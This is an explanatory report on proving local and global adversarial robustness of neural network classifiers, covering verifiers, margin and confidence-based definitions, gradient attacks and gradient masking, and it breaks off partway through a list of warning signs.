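# Global adversarial robustness of neural networks: why it is hard to prove and which weaker guarantees are available

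## Networks, perturbations and what counts as a proof

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the readings of a sensor, and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. The classifier is robust to the extent that small changes to the input do not change the label. Local robustness concerns one particular input and the inputs close to it. Global robustness concerns every input in some large region. Verification means trying to determine by mathematical proof whether a network is robust in either sense. Testing cannot settle this because there are effectively infinitely many possible inputs. As Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) note in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a network that performs well on a large sample may still fail on inputs outside it.

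Local proofs exist for much larger networks than global proofs do. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) report that local tools can handle networks with thousands of neurons. The largest network for which they prove a global property has 500 neurons.

### ReLU classifiers

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, and each layer consists of simple units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the result. In most of the networks that verifiers handle, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. With the weights of layer i in a matrix Wᵢ and its biases in a vector bᵢ, the layer computes

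zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where z₀ is the input. Training chooses the weights and biases. Verification starts afterwards, from a function that no longer changes.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a ReLU active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network computes a linear function. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, with one piece for each pattern of active and inactive neurons that some input produces. Each piece is easy to analyse, but there can be very many of them.

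The last layer of a classifier produces one score per label, usually without a final ReLU, and the predicted class is the label with the highest score. (The aircraft networks described below follow the opposite convention: the lowest score wins.) The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. To turn scores s₁, …, sₖ into numbers that look like probabilities, practitioners apply the softmax function:

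softmaxᵢ(s) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ)).

Softmax turns scores of 3, 1 and 0 into roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network's confidence is the softmax value of the predicted class, here 0.84. The formula does not guarantee that predictions with confidence 0.84 are right 84% of the time. Katz and colleagues instead use "confidence" for the raw score.

With two classes, the confidence exceeds a threshold τ exactly when the margin exceeds ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. With more classes, a margin of that size is still necessary but may not be sufficient, because the other classes also take some of the total probability.

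### A network small enough to work out by hand

The running example of Athavale and colleagues has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. All its biases are zero, and it computes

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

for x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, that is, on the unit square [0,1]². To make it a classifier, let the label be A if f exceeds 1 and B otherwise.

On the square x1 + x2 is never negative, so the first ReLU changes nothing. The second depends on which coordinate is larger. Where x1 ≥ x2, the function is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. Where x1 < x2, the second term vanishes and x1 + x2 remains. One expression covers both cases:

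f(x) = x1 + max(x1, x2).

Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so f lies between 0 and 2. Because f is continuous and equals 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 0), its range is exactly [0, 2]. The border between the labels runs straight up from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and then diagonally to the corner (0, 1), with A on the right.

To define a confidence, take f as the score of A and the constant 1 as the score of B. The margin is then |f − 1|, which is at most 1, so the confidence is at most 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A guarantee that covered only predictions with confidence above 0.9 would hold trivially for this network, because it makes no such predictions.

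### Measuring a perturbation

A claim about small changes needs a measure of size, and two are common. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 0.1 to both inputs of the small network is a perturbation of size 0.1 in L-infinity and about 0.14 in L2. The inputs within ε of a point form a box in L-infinity and a ball in L2. Liu and colleagues say L-infinity is popular because boxes lead to linear constraints, which suit the solvers that many verifiers rely on.

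In high dimensions, the L-infinity and L2 sizes of the same perturbation can differ greatly. A change of 0.1 to every pixel of a 784-pixel image has an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is stated. Image pixel values are usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε is often written as a fraction of 255 because a standard pixel has 256 brightness levels. Under the L-infinity norm, an ε of 1/255 allows each colour value to change by one level.

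A perturbation of at most 0.1 per coordinate changes f by at most 0.2, because the first term, x1, and the second term, the larger of the two coordinates, each change by at most 0.1. The step from (0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0) attains this bound, since f goes from 1 to 1.2. That step changes only one coordinate, so its L2 size is also 0.1, and 0.2 is the worst case in both norms. The two worst cases differ in the part of the square where x2 stays larger than x1. There f = x1 + x2, and an L2 step of 0.1 changes f by at most about 0.14.

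The same step changes the input's label from B to A. When the designers don't want such a change, the second input is an adversarial example. Katz and colleagues give the standard example of an image distorted too slightly for the human eye to notice, to which the network assigns a completely different label. They add that attackers can exploit this effect in the physical world, which is why it worries builders of autonomous vehicles. The designers' intent matters to the definition because every classifier that uses two labels on a connected region has a border somewhere, and close to that border a tiny step will change the label that even a perfect classifier assigns.

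### Three answers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a claim about it, for example that every input within 0.1 of some point gets the same label. It can return a proof that the claim holds, a counterexample that refutes it, or "unknown". With ε = 0.1 in the L-infinity norm, all three results occur in the small network using a method that needs very little computation. The method works out the lowest and highest value each neuron can take and combines these bounds. If the bounds don't prove the claim, it runs the network on a few corner points of the allowed input region.

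- At (0.8, 0.2), the sum x1 + x2 stays between 0.8 and 1.2 and the difference x1 − x2 between 0.4 and 0.8. So f is at least 1.2, every nearby input gets label A, and the method has a proof.
- At (0.5, 0), the same calculation gives f between 0.7 and 1.3, which decides nothing. Running the network on the corner (0.6, 0) produces label A where (0.5, 0) has label B, and that is a counterexample.
- At (0.65, 0.3), the calculation gives f between 0.9 and 1.7. No corner has label B, and the method must return "unknown". The claim is nevertheless true. Throughout this box x1 is the larger coordinate, so f = 2·x1, which is never below 1.1.

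The third case goes wrong because the method adds the lowest possible sum to the lowest possible difference. The sum is lowest when x2 is small and the difference is lowest when x2 is large, so no single input gives both lowest values.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a network robust when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query. The corner-checking method is sound but incomplete. Definitions vary a little. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true claim. They note that, under this definition, a plain search for adversarial examples is complete if it answers "robust" whenever it finds none. Such a search is also unsound, so it is of little use for proofs.

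Both kinds of shortcoming appear among the entrants to VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe SobolBox, a tool that estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled and optimised points. The true range can be wider than the estimate, and the tool's proofs are, in its own description, "high-confidence but unsound". SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, runs one attack and one family of bound calculations, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds. The organisers treat a wrong answer as worse than an inconclusive one. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

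Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but proofs are harder to audit, and a method that is sound on paper can still have bugs in its code. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such bugs with queries that contain planted counterexamples that are hard for ordinary attacks to find. In the version that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every query had a counterexample, so any claimed proof indicated a fault in the verifier.

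A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle a query only if it has enough time, and when it runs out, the user cannot tell it from an incomplete one. Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, the winning tool of 2026, on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per query, it left 2,994 of 60,000 queries unresolved, about 5% overall and 14% for one of the networks.

Proofs normally concern an ideal network that computes with real numbers, while a deployed network rounds at every step. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of additions, which can differ between machines, can also affect the result. The researchers used these differences to build networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the computing environment, and every verifier they tested failed to detect it. A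 robustness proof for the ideal network therefore applies to a deployed copy only with an additional argument about rounding.

### Stable and unstable neurons

A ReLU neuron is stable in a region if its input keeps one sign there. It then either always passes its input through or always outputs zero, so a verifier can treat it exactly as a linear function. A neuron is unstable if its input can be negative or positive within the region. In the small network, the first neuron receives x1 + x2, which lies between 0 and 2 on the square, so it is stable. The second receives x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 1, so it is unstable.

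Whether a neuron is stable depends on both the neuron and the input region. Within 0.1 of (0.65, 0.3), x1 − x2 stays between 0.15 and 0.55, so the second neuron is stable. A verifier that keeps the formulas, instead of only their lowest and highest values, can then add x1 + x2 to x1 − x2, get 2·x1, and answer the query that the faster method could not.

On the whole square this no longer works, because no single linear formula describes the second neuron. One way out is a relaxation, which replaces the neuron's exact behaviour by a simpler set that contains it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. Putting this line in place of the second neuron gives

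f(x) ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

The bound is valid but loose, since the true maximum is 2. Athavale and colleagues use a wider band around the ReLU in their worked example and get a bound of 3, which is also the sum of the two neurons' separate maxima. A verifier using either bound could not prove the true claim that f stays below 2.2.

The alternative is to split the square into the part where the second neuron is active and the part where it is inactive. In the first part f = 2·x1 and in the second f = x1 + x2, and neither exceeds 2. The split gives the exact answer but takes two calculations instead of one. That is manageable here, but each additional unstable neuron may require another split.

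### The test cases

Most published results concern a few datasets and networks. The network sizes below come from Ladner and colleagues' list for VNN-COMP, except those for HAR, which come from Athavale and colleagues.

| Test case | Task | Inputs | Typical network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories that keep aircraft from colliding | 5 | 300 neurons in 6 layers; 45 such networks |
| HAR | Recognising a person's activity (walking, standing and so on) from sensor data | 561 | 500 neurons |
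| MNIST | Recognising handwritten digits | 784 | 1,750 neurons in 7 layers |
| CIFAR-10 | Sorting small colour images into ten classes | 3,072 | 1,750 neurons in 7 layers; convolutional networks are larger |
| ImageNet | Classifying photographs | 150,528 | VGG-16, with 138 million parameters |

Papers sometimes give a network's size in neurons and sometimes in parameters (the weights and biases), which are far more numerous. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, and the MNIST network has 1,750 neurons and about 575,000 parameters. For verification, the number of neurons is usually more useful because it sets an upper limit on the number of unstable neurons.

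In verification, a "mid-sized" network has roughly a thousand to hundreds of thousands of neurons. The ACAS Xu and HAR networks are smaller than that, and the MNIST network is near the lower end of the range. Current language models, which have billions of parameters or more, are far larger.

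## Local and global robustness defined

Write class(x) for the label a network gives to input x, and ‖x − y‖ for the distance between two inputs in whichever norm applies. A network is locally robust at an input x₀, with perturbation size ε, if

for every x in X with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε: class(x) = class(x₀).

Here X is the input domain, the set of inputs under consideration. The point x₀ stays fixed and only x varies.

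The right ε differs from point to point. In the small network of the previous section, (0.8, 0.2) keeps its label for every ε below 0.3 in the L-infinity norm, while (0.51, 0) loses its label at 0.01. Katz and colleagues observe that a point deep inside a region should keep its label under large perturbations, whereas a tiny ε may be acceptable near a border, so the designer has to choose ε separately for each point. A solver can find the largest ε that holds at a given point by binary search, but the designer still has to decide how large ε should be there.

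Local proofs also leave robustness unproven at every input that was not checked. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, add that even if a designer could list all the relevant neighbourhoods, verifying them would take too long, since each one takes a noticeable amount of time. In a control system, the designer may not be able to list them in advance. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, give the example of proving that a vehicle will not collide in the next three seconds, which depends on inputs that nobody has seen yet.

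The obvious remedy is to let x₀ vary as well:

for every x and y in X with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε: class(x) = class(y).

A counterexample to global robustness is a pair of inputs, so checking the property means comparing two runs of the same network. Computer scientists call this kind of property a 2-safety property.

### Why the direct extension fails

No classifier that uses two labels on a connected domain satisfies this condition, for any positive ε. Suppose X is a box and the network gives label A to a point a and label B to a point b.

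1. Draw the straight line from a to b. The box contains all of it.
2. Mark a finite list of points along the line, starting at a and ending at b, with gaps of at most ε.
3. The first point has label A and the last has label B, so somewhere in the list the label changes from one point to the next.
4. Those two neighbours lie within ε of each other and have different labels, which violates the condition.

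For the small network with ε = 0.1, consider eleven points spaced 0.1 apart on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The network labels the first six B and the last five A, so the pair (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0) violates global robustness.

The argument assumes only that the network has two labels, so it holds whatever the network's size or training and whether or not it uses ReLUs. A smaller ε only makes the list of points longer. X can be any connected set, not just a box, because a chain of points with gaps of at most ε joins any two points in such a set, even where the straight line between them leaves it. This first obstacle to global robustness is therefore logical, and faster verifiers cannot remove it.

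Digital inputs have the same problem. If every pixel has 256 brightness levels and ε is below 1/255, no two different images are within ε of each other, so the condition holds trivially. From 1/255 upwards, the chain argument applies again, in steps of one brightness level. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, make the corresponding point for categorical features, where distance is the number of features that differ. No feature can change when ε is below 1, and every non-constant classifier fails the condition once ε reaches 1.

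Izza and Marques-Silva also draw the stronger conclusion that certifying robustness is futile and that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be. This is right about a claim to robustness at every input but wrong about a local certificate. They infer it from cases such as a linear classifier with one input, trained on five numbers, whose label switches at about 0.6946. At the training point 0.7 the classifier is locally robust for any ε below 0.0054, but at the switching point it is not robust for any positive ε. The proof at 0.7 with ε = 0.005 is still correct, because it applies only to robustness at that point.

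### Bounding how far the scores move

One repair drops the labels and looks at the scores. Write s_ℓ(x) for the score of label ℓ. Katz and colleagues call a network globally robust in a domain X if

for every x and y in X with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, and every label ℓ: |s_ℓ(x) − s_ℓ(y)| < β.

(They write δ for the perturbation size and ε for the bound on the output.) Borders are no longer a problem, because one score may overtake another near a border as long as neither changes by more than the bound. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same definition, applied to one output at a time over the network's whole input domain, and look for the smallest β that holds for a given ε. This means solving an optimisation problem to find the two nearby inputs whose outputs differ most. In their worked example, a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, a perturbation of 0.1 can change the output by up to 0.2. The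 small network in this report happens to have the same worst case.

A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. It gives a bound of this kind, β = Lε, for every ε. For the small network in the L-infinity norm, L is 2.

The definition doesn't directly address whether the classification changes. In the small network, an output change from 0.95 to 1.05 changes the label, while a change twice as large, from 1.4 to 1.6, does not. Izza and Marques-Silva object to using the definition for classifiers for this reason, as do Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen. The objection is weaker when a system uses the output as a number. For example, Wang and colleagues apply their bound to a vision network inside a control loop, where safety depends on the error in the network's estimate.

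The condition also has a local version, in which x is fixed at a point x₀ and only y varies. Katz and colleagues recommended this version in 2017 as a compromise, since it also makes sense near a border. They tested it at five arbitrary input points on one ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, with a perturbation size of 0.018. The condition held with β = 0.01 at three of the points, with β = 0.02 at four and with β = 0.03 at all five.

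If every score changes by less than β, the difference between any two scores changes by less than 2β, so an input with a margin of at least 2β keeps its label.

### Requiring a margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen build the margin into the property itself. A network is globally robust for class c at margin δ if

for every x in X with class(x) = c and margin(x) ≥ δ, and every allowed perturbation x′ of x: class(x′) = c.

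The allowed perturbations may be all changes of up to ε per pixel, or changes such as brightening an image, shifting it or blackening a patch. A targeted variant of the definition forbids only certain mistakes. For example, a designer might accept that a perturbed image of a dog is classified as a cat, but not as a truck.

The useful quantity is the smallest δ for which the property holds. Finding it means finding, among the inputs that a perturbation can push out of their class, the one classified with the largest margin. In the small network, a perturbation of 0.1 changes f by at most 0.2, so a score at least 0.2 away from the threshold of 1 cannot cross it. The point (0.6, 0), with a score of 1.2, can just reach the threshold, since (0.5, 0) scores exactly 1. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen count a tie as a failure, so the smallest sufficient margin under their definition is 0.2 plus the smallest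 step that the computer can represent.

The condition guarantees nothing about inputs below the margin. In the small network, these inputs form a band around the border that covers 28% of the square. Except for some points on the band's edge, every input in the band has a neighbour with the other label, so the condition excludes no more than it must. In other networks it may exclude more, because an input with a small margin can still be locally robust if the scores are nearly flat around it.

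### Requiring confidence at one input or at both

A margin is in raw score units, which mean different things in different networks. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the softmax confidence instead. With conf(x) for the confidence at x and a threshold τ, their condition is

for every x and y in X with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ: class(x) = class(y).

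Each feature may have its own ε. The same template also covers fairness when the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender and are nearly the same in every other feature.

With two classes, a confidence threshold is equivalent to a margin threshold, but with more classes the same margin can correspond to different confidences. In a ten-class network, a margin of ln 9 (about 2.2) gives a confidence of almost 0.9 if only one other class scores close to the top class, but 0.5 if the other nine classes all tie.

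The condition is one-sided, since only x has to be confident. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. That pair is a violation. Athavale and colleagues argued in 2026 that it often shouldn't be, because a system that rejects predictions below 80%, or sends them to a person, would never act on the "cat". Their two-sided condition is

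for every x and y in X with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ: class(x) = class(y).

A network that meets the one-sided condition also meets the two-sided one, at the same threshold or any higher one. To show that the reverse is not true, Athavale and colleagues use a network with a single input x, which gives label A the score x and label B the score 0, so the border between the labels is at x = 0. With τ = 0.75, the confidence in A exceeds the threshold when x is above ln 3, about 1.1, and the confidence in B exceeds it when x is below −ln 3. The two confident regions are therefore 2 ln 3 apart, about 2.2.

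Now let ε = 1.5. No input confidently labeled A lies within 1.5 of one confidently labeled B, so the two-sided condition holds. But the one-sided condition fails, because x = 1.1 has label A with confidence just above 0.75, and y = −0.4, exactly 1.5 away, has label B with confidence about 0.6.

The one-sided condition requires every confident input to be more than ε from any input with another label. The two-sided condition requires this distance only between confident inputs with different labels. On a box, the one-sided condition at ε implies the two-sided condition at 2ε. If inputs confidently labeled A and B were within 2ε of each other, the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels. For the one-input network, the one-sided condition holds for ε up to ln 3 and the two-sided condition holds for ε up to 2 ln 3, which is exactly twice as far.

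The two-sided condition gives up protection against an attacker who only wants to lower the network's confidence. Such an attacker can still cause the system to reject an input that the network would have classified confidently. If the system has no procedure for rejecting low-confidence predictions, the attacker can make it act on a wrong one.

Both conditions depend on something that has no effect on the labels. Multiply all the scores of a network by 10, and every label stays the same, as does every adversarial example, but the confidences rise. Practitioners do rescale scores after training, to bring confidence into line with observed accuracy. For the small network, with τ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the outcome depends entirely on the factor:

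| Scores multiplied by | Confident when f is further from 1 than | One-sided condition | Two-sided condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 (never happens) | holds vacuously | holds vacuously |
| 10 | 0.22 | holds | holds |
| 20 | 0.11 | fails | holds |
| 30 | 0.07 | fails | fails |

With a factor of 20, for example, the point (0.56, 0) has a score 0.12 above the threshold and counts as confident, but (0.46, 0) has the other label. A confidence threshold is therefore meaningful only for one scaling of the network's scores, and proofs at τ = 0.9 for two different networks are not comparable without further information.

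### Restricting the input domain

The proof that direct global robustness fails relies on a chain of inputs that stays inside the domain. If the domain consists of separate pieces more than ε apart, the original condition can hold without any margin or threshold. For example, we can restrict the small network to inputs where either both coordinates are at most 0.4 or x1 is at least 0.6. Every input in the first piece has label B, and every input in the second has label A. At ε = 0.1, no allowed pair has one input in each piece, so the original condition holds.

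The designer excludes every input in the gap, so they need some reason to believe that none will occur. The network must also give each connected piece a single label. Shrinking a box doesn't help with this, since the smaller box is still connected. Athavale and colleagues restrict the ACAS Xu network to a box in which three of the five scaled inputs vary by less than 0.1, and they still need a confidence threshold.

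Some fairness verifiers split the domain by categorical features and compare only inputs with the same values for those features. Athavale and colleagues objected in 2024 that this approach is unsuitable for robustness because it rules out any change of label due to continuous inputs alone. It also misses counterexamples whose two inputs fall into different parts of the domain.

More generally, the domain can be the set of inputs that satisfy explicit constraints, if someone can write them down. Other researchers replace the domain with a finite dataset and average local results over it, or train the network to return "no answer" near its decision boundary.

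### Cases that test the definitions

A network that gives every input the same label satisfies the original condition, the margin condition and both confidence conditions for any ε and τ. It can still violate the bound on score changes, because the scores can change a lot without changing the top label.

A published robustness result can hide the fact that a network always predicts the same label. With two classes, every prediction except a tie has a confidence above 0.5. A network that met the one-sided condition at every threshold above 0.5 would therefore predict only one label on a connected domain, unless a band of exact ties at least ε wide separated the two labels. Athavale and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small network predicting whether law students pass the bar exam was robust for confidence values above 0.5. Its 94% accuracy does not show that it ever predicts a failure,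 since always predicting "pass" would also be accurate if few students fail. Researchers who report such a result should also show that the network predicts both labels on the domain.

None of the definitions refers to the correct label either. If a two-class network's predicted labels were swapped everywhere, it would be exactly as robust as before but would misclassify every input it had classified correctly. For local robustness, researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust at ε. A global counterpart would need the correct label of every input in the domain, which nobody has.

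A network can also meet a confidence condition by never being confident, as the small network does at τ = 0.9. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this risk. As a light check, their tool runs the network at the centres of the regions it examines and looks for an input above the threshold. It found one for every benchmark except ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu proofs are sound, but they may not cover any input. The margin condition has the same weakness. If a perturbation can turn any input into any other, the smallest sufficient margin lies just above the largest margin the network ever produces, so the guarantee covers no inputs. A proof is therefore much more informative when reported with the share of realistic inputs that exceed the threshold.

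### Meaningless inputs

There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 784-pixel images with 256 brightness levels, and nearly all of them look like static. A network may well give some of this static a confident label. If two such images are within ε of each other and have different confident labels, the network fails every confidence-based property above, even if it is robust on every photograph and handwritten digit. One can therefore object that verifying a global property mostly means checking inputs that no user will ever supply.

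Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that their property could in principle cover only meaningful inputs, but that this would require a formal description of those inputs, which generally doesn't exist. For example, no known formula separates images that show a digit from those that don't. Proving the property for all inputs is a safe substitute, because it covers the meaningful ones too.

This reply works for proofs, because a property that holds everywhere also holds for real images. It works much less well when the verifier finds a pair of noise images that violates the property. The designer then learns almost nothing about real images, and the smallest sufficient margin may be far larger than real images require. This will happen more often as the share of noise in the domain grows.

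The usual alternative is a probability distribution over inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva object that researchers have to infer this distribution from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that it makes odd inputs unlikely without excluding them. They see more promise in explicit constraints, which are realistic for tables of personal data or sensor readings with known physical ranges. A constraint could exclude a record that describes a person as elderly but gives a young age. Izza and Marques-Silva knew of no earlier work on robustness that had excluded such inputs.

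## Attacks that find adversarial inputs

An attack is a program that searches for an adversarial example near a given input. It tries to maximise a loss, which measures how badly the network does on the correct label, over all inputs within ε of the given one. One common loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability. Another is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the correct class, which is positive exactly when the network gets the label wrong.

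A white-box attack can use the network's weights. A black-box attack can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

### Following the gradient

Most white-box attacks use the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each input coordinate increases. After the network runs on an input (the forward pass), a backward pass works through the layers in reverse to compute the whole gradient, which takes a similar amount of computation. For an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input values, one backward pass shows which way to move each value to increase the loss.

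The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once. It moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)),

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss and sign turns each entry into 1, −1 or 0. If the network were linear throughout the box of allowed inputs, this would be the worst possible perturbation in the L-infinity norm.

At the point (0.55, 0.2), the small network has f = 1.1 and the label is A. Here f = 2·x1, so the gradient of f is (2, 0). With ε = 0.1, the attack lowers f by reducing x1 by 0.1 and leaving x2 unchanged. At the new point, (0.45, 0.2), f is 0.9 and the label is B. The attack takes one forward pass, one backward pass and another forward pass to check the result.

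A single step can fail when the gradient changes inside the box. At (0.57, 0.54), f is 1.14 and the gradient is again (2, 0), so the method moves to (0.47, 0.54). There x2 is the larger coordinate, so f is 0.47 + 0.54 = 1.01 and the label is still A.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each step. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call it the most popular way to test robustness. In the L-infinity norm, its update is

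xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ))),

where η is the step size and P is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For a box, this means clipping each coordinate separately. A coordinate that has moved more than ε from its starting value goes back to exactly ε away, and a pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the end of that range. For an L2 ball, the projection shortens a perturbation that is too long until its length is ε.

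In the small network, PGD with η = 0.1 continues from (0.47, 0.54), where the gradient of f is (1, 1), and steps to (0.37, 0.44). The first coordinate has moved 0.2 from its starting value of 0.57, so the projection returns it to 0.47. At (0.47, 0.44), f is 0.94 and the label is B.

In a large network, PGD can get stuck at a point from which no small step raises the loss. Researchers therefore start it from several random points in the allowed region and keep the best result. The number of restarts can greatly affect the measured accuracy. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tested an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations on perturbations of up to 2.5 in the L2 norm. Its accuracy was 69.2% after one run of PGD, 51.3% after 10 restarts and 36.0% after 100. A different attack, described below, reduced it to 2.4%.

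### What a found example proves

If an attack finds an input within ε of x₀ that the network labels differently from x₀, the network is not locally robust at x₀ for that ε or any larger one. This does not settle whether the network is robust at other points. A failed attack does not prove robustness, even at x₀, unless it has tried every allowed input. That is impossible in practice, since a single MNIST image can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours (Mu and Lim, 2025, *Get Global Guarantees*).

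*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) treats verification as a search for the largest violation of a property. Any input that an attack tries gives a lower bound on that violation, while a verifier's relaxation gives an upper bound. At the point (0.65, 0.3) in the small network, with ε = 0.1, the lowest f that any attack can find is 1.1. The simple bound calculation in the first section guaranteed only that f is at least 0.9. The threshold of 1 lies between the two, so the query remains undecided until a verifier finds a better bound.

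A found example also refutes any global claim that covers the pair, but the pair has to meet the conditions of the claim. The points (0.55, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.2) have different labels, and both have a margin of 0.1. Their effect on the global properties of the previous section, with ε = 0.1, is as follows:

| Global claim | Does this pair refute it? |
|---|---|
| Any two inputs within ε have the same label | Yes |
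| f changes by less than β | Only if β is at most 0.2 |
| Inputs with a margin of at least δ keep their label | Only if δ is at most 0.1 |
| Either confidence condition, τ = 0.9, scores multiplied by 20 | No, because neither point is confident |
| Either confidence condition, τ = 0.9, scores multiplied by 30 | Yes, because both points are confident |

The one-sided condition with a factor of 20 is false, as shown earlier, but only other pairs are counterexamples to it. An attack on a global claim can search for such a pair because it can choose both the starting input and the perturbation.

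An attack that stops as soon as the label changes is a poor test of the two-sided condition, because the network usually has low confidence in the new label just past the border. To refute the condition, the attack must continue until the network assigns high confidence to the wrong label.

### Masked gradients

Gradient attacks fail when adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't point towards them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose the small network rounds both inputs to two decimal places before using them. This hardly changes the labels, but f is now flat except for tiny jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM and PGD without a random start therefore never move from (0.55, 0.2), and they miss (0.45, 0.2), which still has label B.

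Even an ordinary softmax can mask gradients. Multiplying the small network's scores by 2,000 raises the margin at (0.55, 0.2) to 200. The softmax probability of label B is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes exactly zero, although the scaling changes no labels. Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack using cross-entropy, but 41.16% under one using a loss that scaling doesn't affect.

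*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how often masked gradients had misled researchers. It examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, without exceeding the perturbation sizes in the original papers.

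They used a different technique for each type of masking:

- When a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attack runs the real network forwards but replaces that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. In the rounded version of the small network, treating the rounding as if it did nothing gives the gradient (2, 0) again, and the attack succeeds.
- When a defence changes the input or the network at random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
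- When a defence runs a long optimisation loop before classifying, which makes gradients vanish or explode, the attack rewrites the problem in terms of variables that avoid the loop.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reached similar conclusions, partly by using attacks that don't need gradients. One of these attacks changes the input slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then uses the difference between the two outputs to estimate which way to move.

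The table shows some of the results of both groups. All perturbation sizes are in the L-infinity norm, and 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defence | Test | Accuracy under the weaker attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones) | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
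| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more typical images) | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% | Uesato and colleagues |

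The denoiser had won a competition for defences. The original evaluation had built adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then checked whether they also fooled the classifier with the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the two together, which reduced accuracy to zero without needing to get around gradient masking.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated by an attack, remained effective in both studies. The gradient-free attack found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of images. This is good evidence, though not proof, that PGD missed little on that network. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced accuracy under attack to 30%.

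Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
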